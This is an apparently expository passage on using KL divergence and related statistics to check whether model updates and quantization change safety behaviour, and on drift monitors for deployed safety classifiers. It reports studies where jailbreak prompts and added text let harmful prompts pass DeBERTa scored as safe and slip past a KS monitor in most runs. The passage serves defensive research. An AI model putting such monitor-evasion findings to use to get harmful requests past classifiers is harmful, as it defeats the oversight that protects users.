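If ten sampled answers in the example contain six "yes", three "no" and one "maybe", the average difference in log probability is 0.040. With five, three and two, it is −0.047, although the true divergence can't be negative. Small samples can therefore be misleading when the versions differ. If the two versions give identical probabilities, every difference is zero and so is the estimate, without the upward bias that sampling chance gives a histogram divergence or a Fréchet distance.

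The estimate also doesn't respond to a change in users. If π(x) is the probability of prompt x, the ratio for a prompt and its answer y is

π(x) old(y | x) / [π(x) new(y | x)] = old(y | x) / new(y | x).

The prompt's probability cancels in each ratio, so every ratio is still 1 if twice as many users ask about code but the model stays the same. The choice of prompts still affects which model changes the team can detect. An update that changes only the model's French answers will give a divergence of zero on English prompts, so the fixed prompts should cover the kinds of request that users send.

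In *Integral Probability Boundaries*, Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026) used this estimator to study whether safety test results still hold after a change in how a model runs. The baseline was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, running in a standard development library. They compared it with three versions running in vLLM, a program for serving language models: a regular deployment and two that used the lower-precision formats FP8 and INT4, which save memory.

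Researchers tried to predict how often each version of a model would comply with harmful requests without judging its answers. They used 500 requests from three safety benchmarks and computed a range for each new compliance rate from the original rate and the token probabilities. They then had a language model judge the real answers to check the ranges.

Ranges based on KL divergence, using Pinsker's inequality or a similar bound, were too wide to be very useful. Kulynych and Asoodeh's own method uses the whole distribution of probability ratios instead of only their average logarithm. It gave fairly narrow ranges for the regular vLLM version, within 5 percentage points of the original rate on one benchmark, but its ranges for the lower-precision versions were still wide. Kulynych and Asoodeh suggest that a wide range could mean the model needs a new safety audit.

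KL bounds are weak for long answers because the divergence of a whole answer adds up over its tokens. Pinsker's inequality is uninformative once the total reaches 2 nats. An answer of 512 tokens, the longest in this experiment, reaches that total at an average of 0.004 nats per token. A change as large as the one in the three-token example, repeated at every token, would add up to about 20 nats. Token-level KL can therefore be very sensitive to changes in a model while putting almost no limit on how much the model's behaviour has worsened.

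The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Sampling from the old version estimates KL(old ‖ new), which puts little weight on answers that only the new version gives. Suppose the new version gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, the old version never gives it, and the two otherwise behave the same. KL(old ‖ new) is only 0.010, and the dangerous answer will never appear in samples from the old version. KL(new ‖ old) is infinite, and samples from the new version would eventually include the dangerous answer. A team checking for new failures should therefore sample from both versions.

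Camargo (2026) argues in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that changing a model's weights or its serving software can produce the same output distribution, so a large divergence doesn't show which of the two changed.

### Monitoring safety classifiers

Many language-model services use a separate classifier to score how likely a prompt is to be harmful, which makes monitoring simpler because each prompt gets a single score. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested monitors on four such classifiers. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, requests in mixed languages, or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules). A Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the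 stream.

The monitor raised an alarm on all 800 streams, and Leong counted 86.8% of them as valid detections. The rest failed because of false alarms, either before the shift began or on a matching stream without a shift. With windows of 100 prompts, valid alarms came about 40 prompts after the shift on average. An MMD test on the classifiers' embeddings detected the shift in all 120 streams on which Leong tried it, with false-alarm rates between 0% and 10%, depending on the classifier.

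These high detection rates don't show that the monitors can detect a failing classifier. Most of the new prompts were harmful, so a working classifier should give them higher scores, and an alarm may mean that the classifier is working correctly. In one group of streams, the software truncated long prompts, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 prompts, and the monitor still raised alarms.

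A more worrying case used 22 harmful prompts with added text that made DeBERTa, one of the classifiers, score them as safe. The KS monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Any monitor would have had difficulty with so few prompts, but their scores also looked like those of ordinary harmless prompts. A KL divergence between score histograms would have the same weakness.

Several of Leong's results are relevant to KL divergence and the Fréchet distance, although Leong tested neither. The most important is that the KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless prompts came from a mixture of sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations. Resetting the threshold on representative mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Changing the distance would probably not solve this problem, because the mixed traffic does differ from a narrow reference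 set.

A slow trickle of new prompts is harder to detect. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, the KS test detected the change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of the prompts were shifted. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) needed only 4%, though it took about 930 prompts to raise an alarm. This advantage may not carry over to real traffic. On mixed harmless prompts, one run of the CUSUM had a false-alarm rate of 100% and another had 6.6%, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two.

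Leong's results also support reducing the number of features before estimating KL divergence on embeddings. Leong trained a logistic classifier to tell reference embeddings from shifted ones, as in the density-ratio method for estimating KL. The logistic classifier separated the two sets perfectly for three of the four safety classifiers, so the estimated ratios carried almost no useful information. When Leong tested one of these three without any shift, the logistic classifier still reached 94% accuracy on its training embeddings, but its AUC on held-out embeddings was 0.53, barely better than guessing. Keeping 32 principal components made the ratios usable for the two largest safety classifiers, at least for the jailbreak prompts.

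The Fréchet distance needs the same reduction in the number of features. Llama Guard 3, one of the four classifiers, has 4,096 features per embedding. If these were uncorrelated with variance 1, an unshifted window of 100 prompts would have an average Fréchet distance of about 7,000 from a very large reference set. With 32 features, the average would be about 3. MMD's success shows that the embeddings change when harmful prompts arrive, so a Fréchet monitor with few features would probably detect many of the same shifts if they change the mean or covariance.
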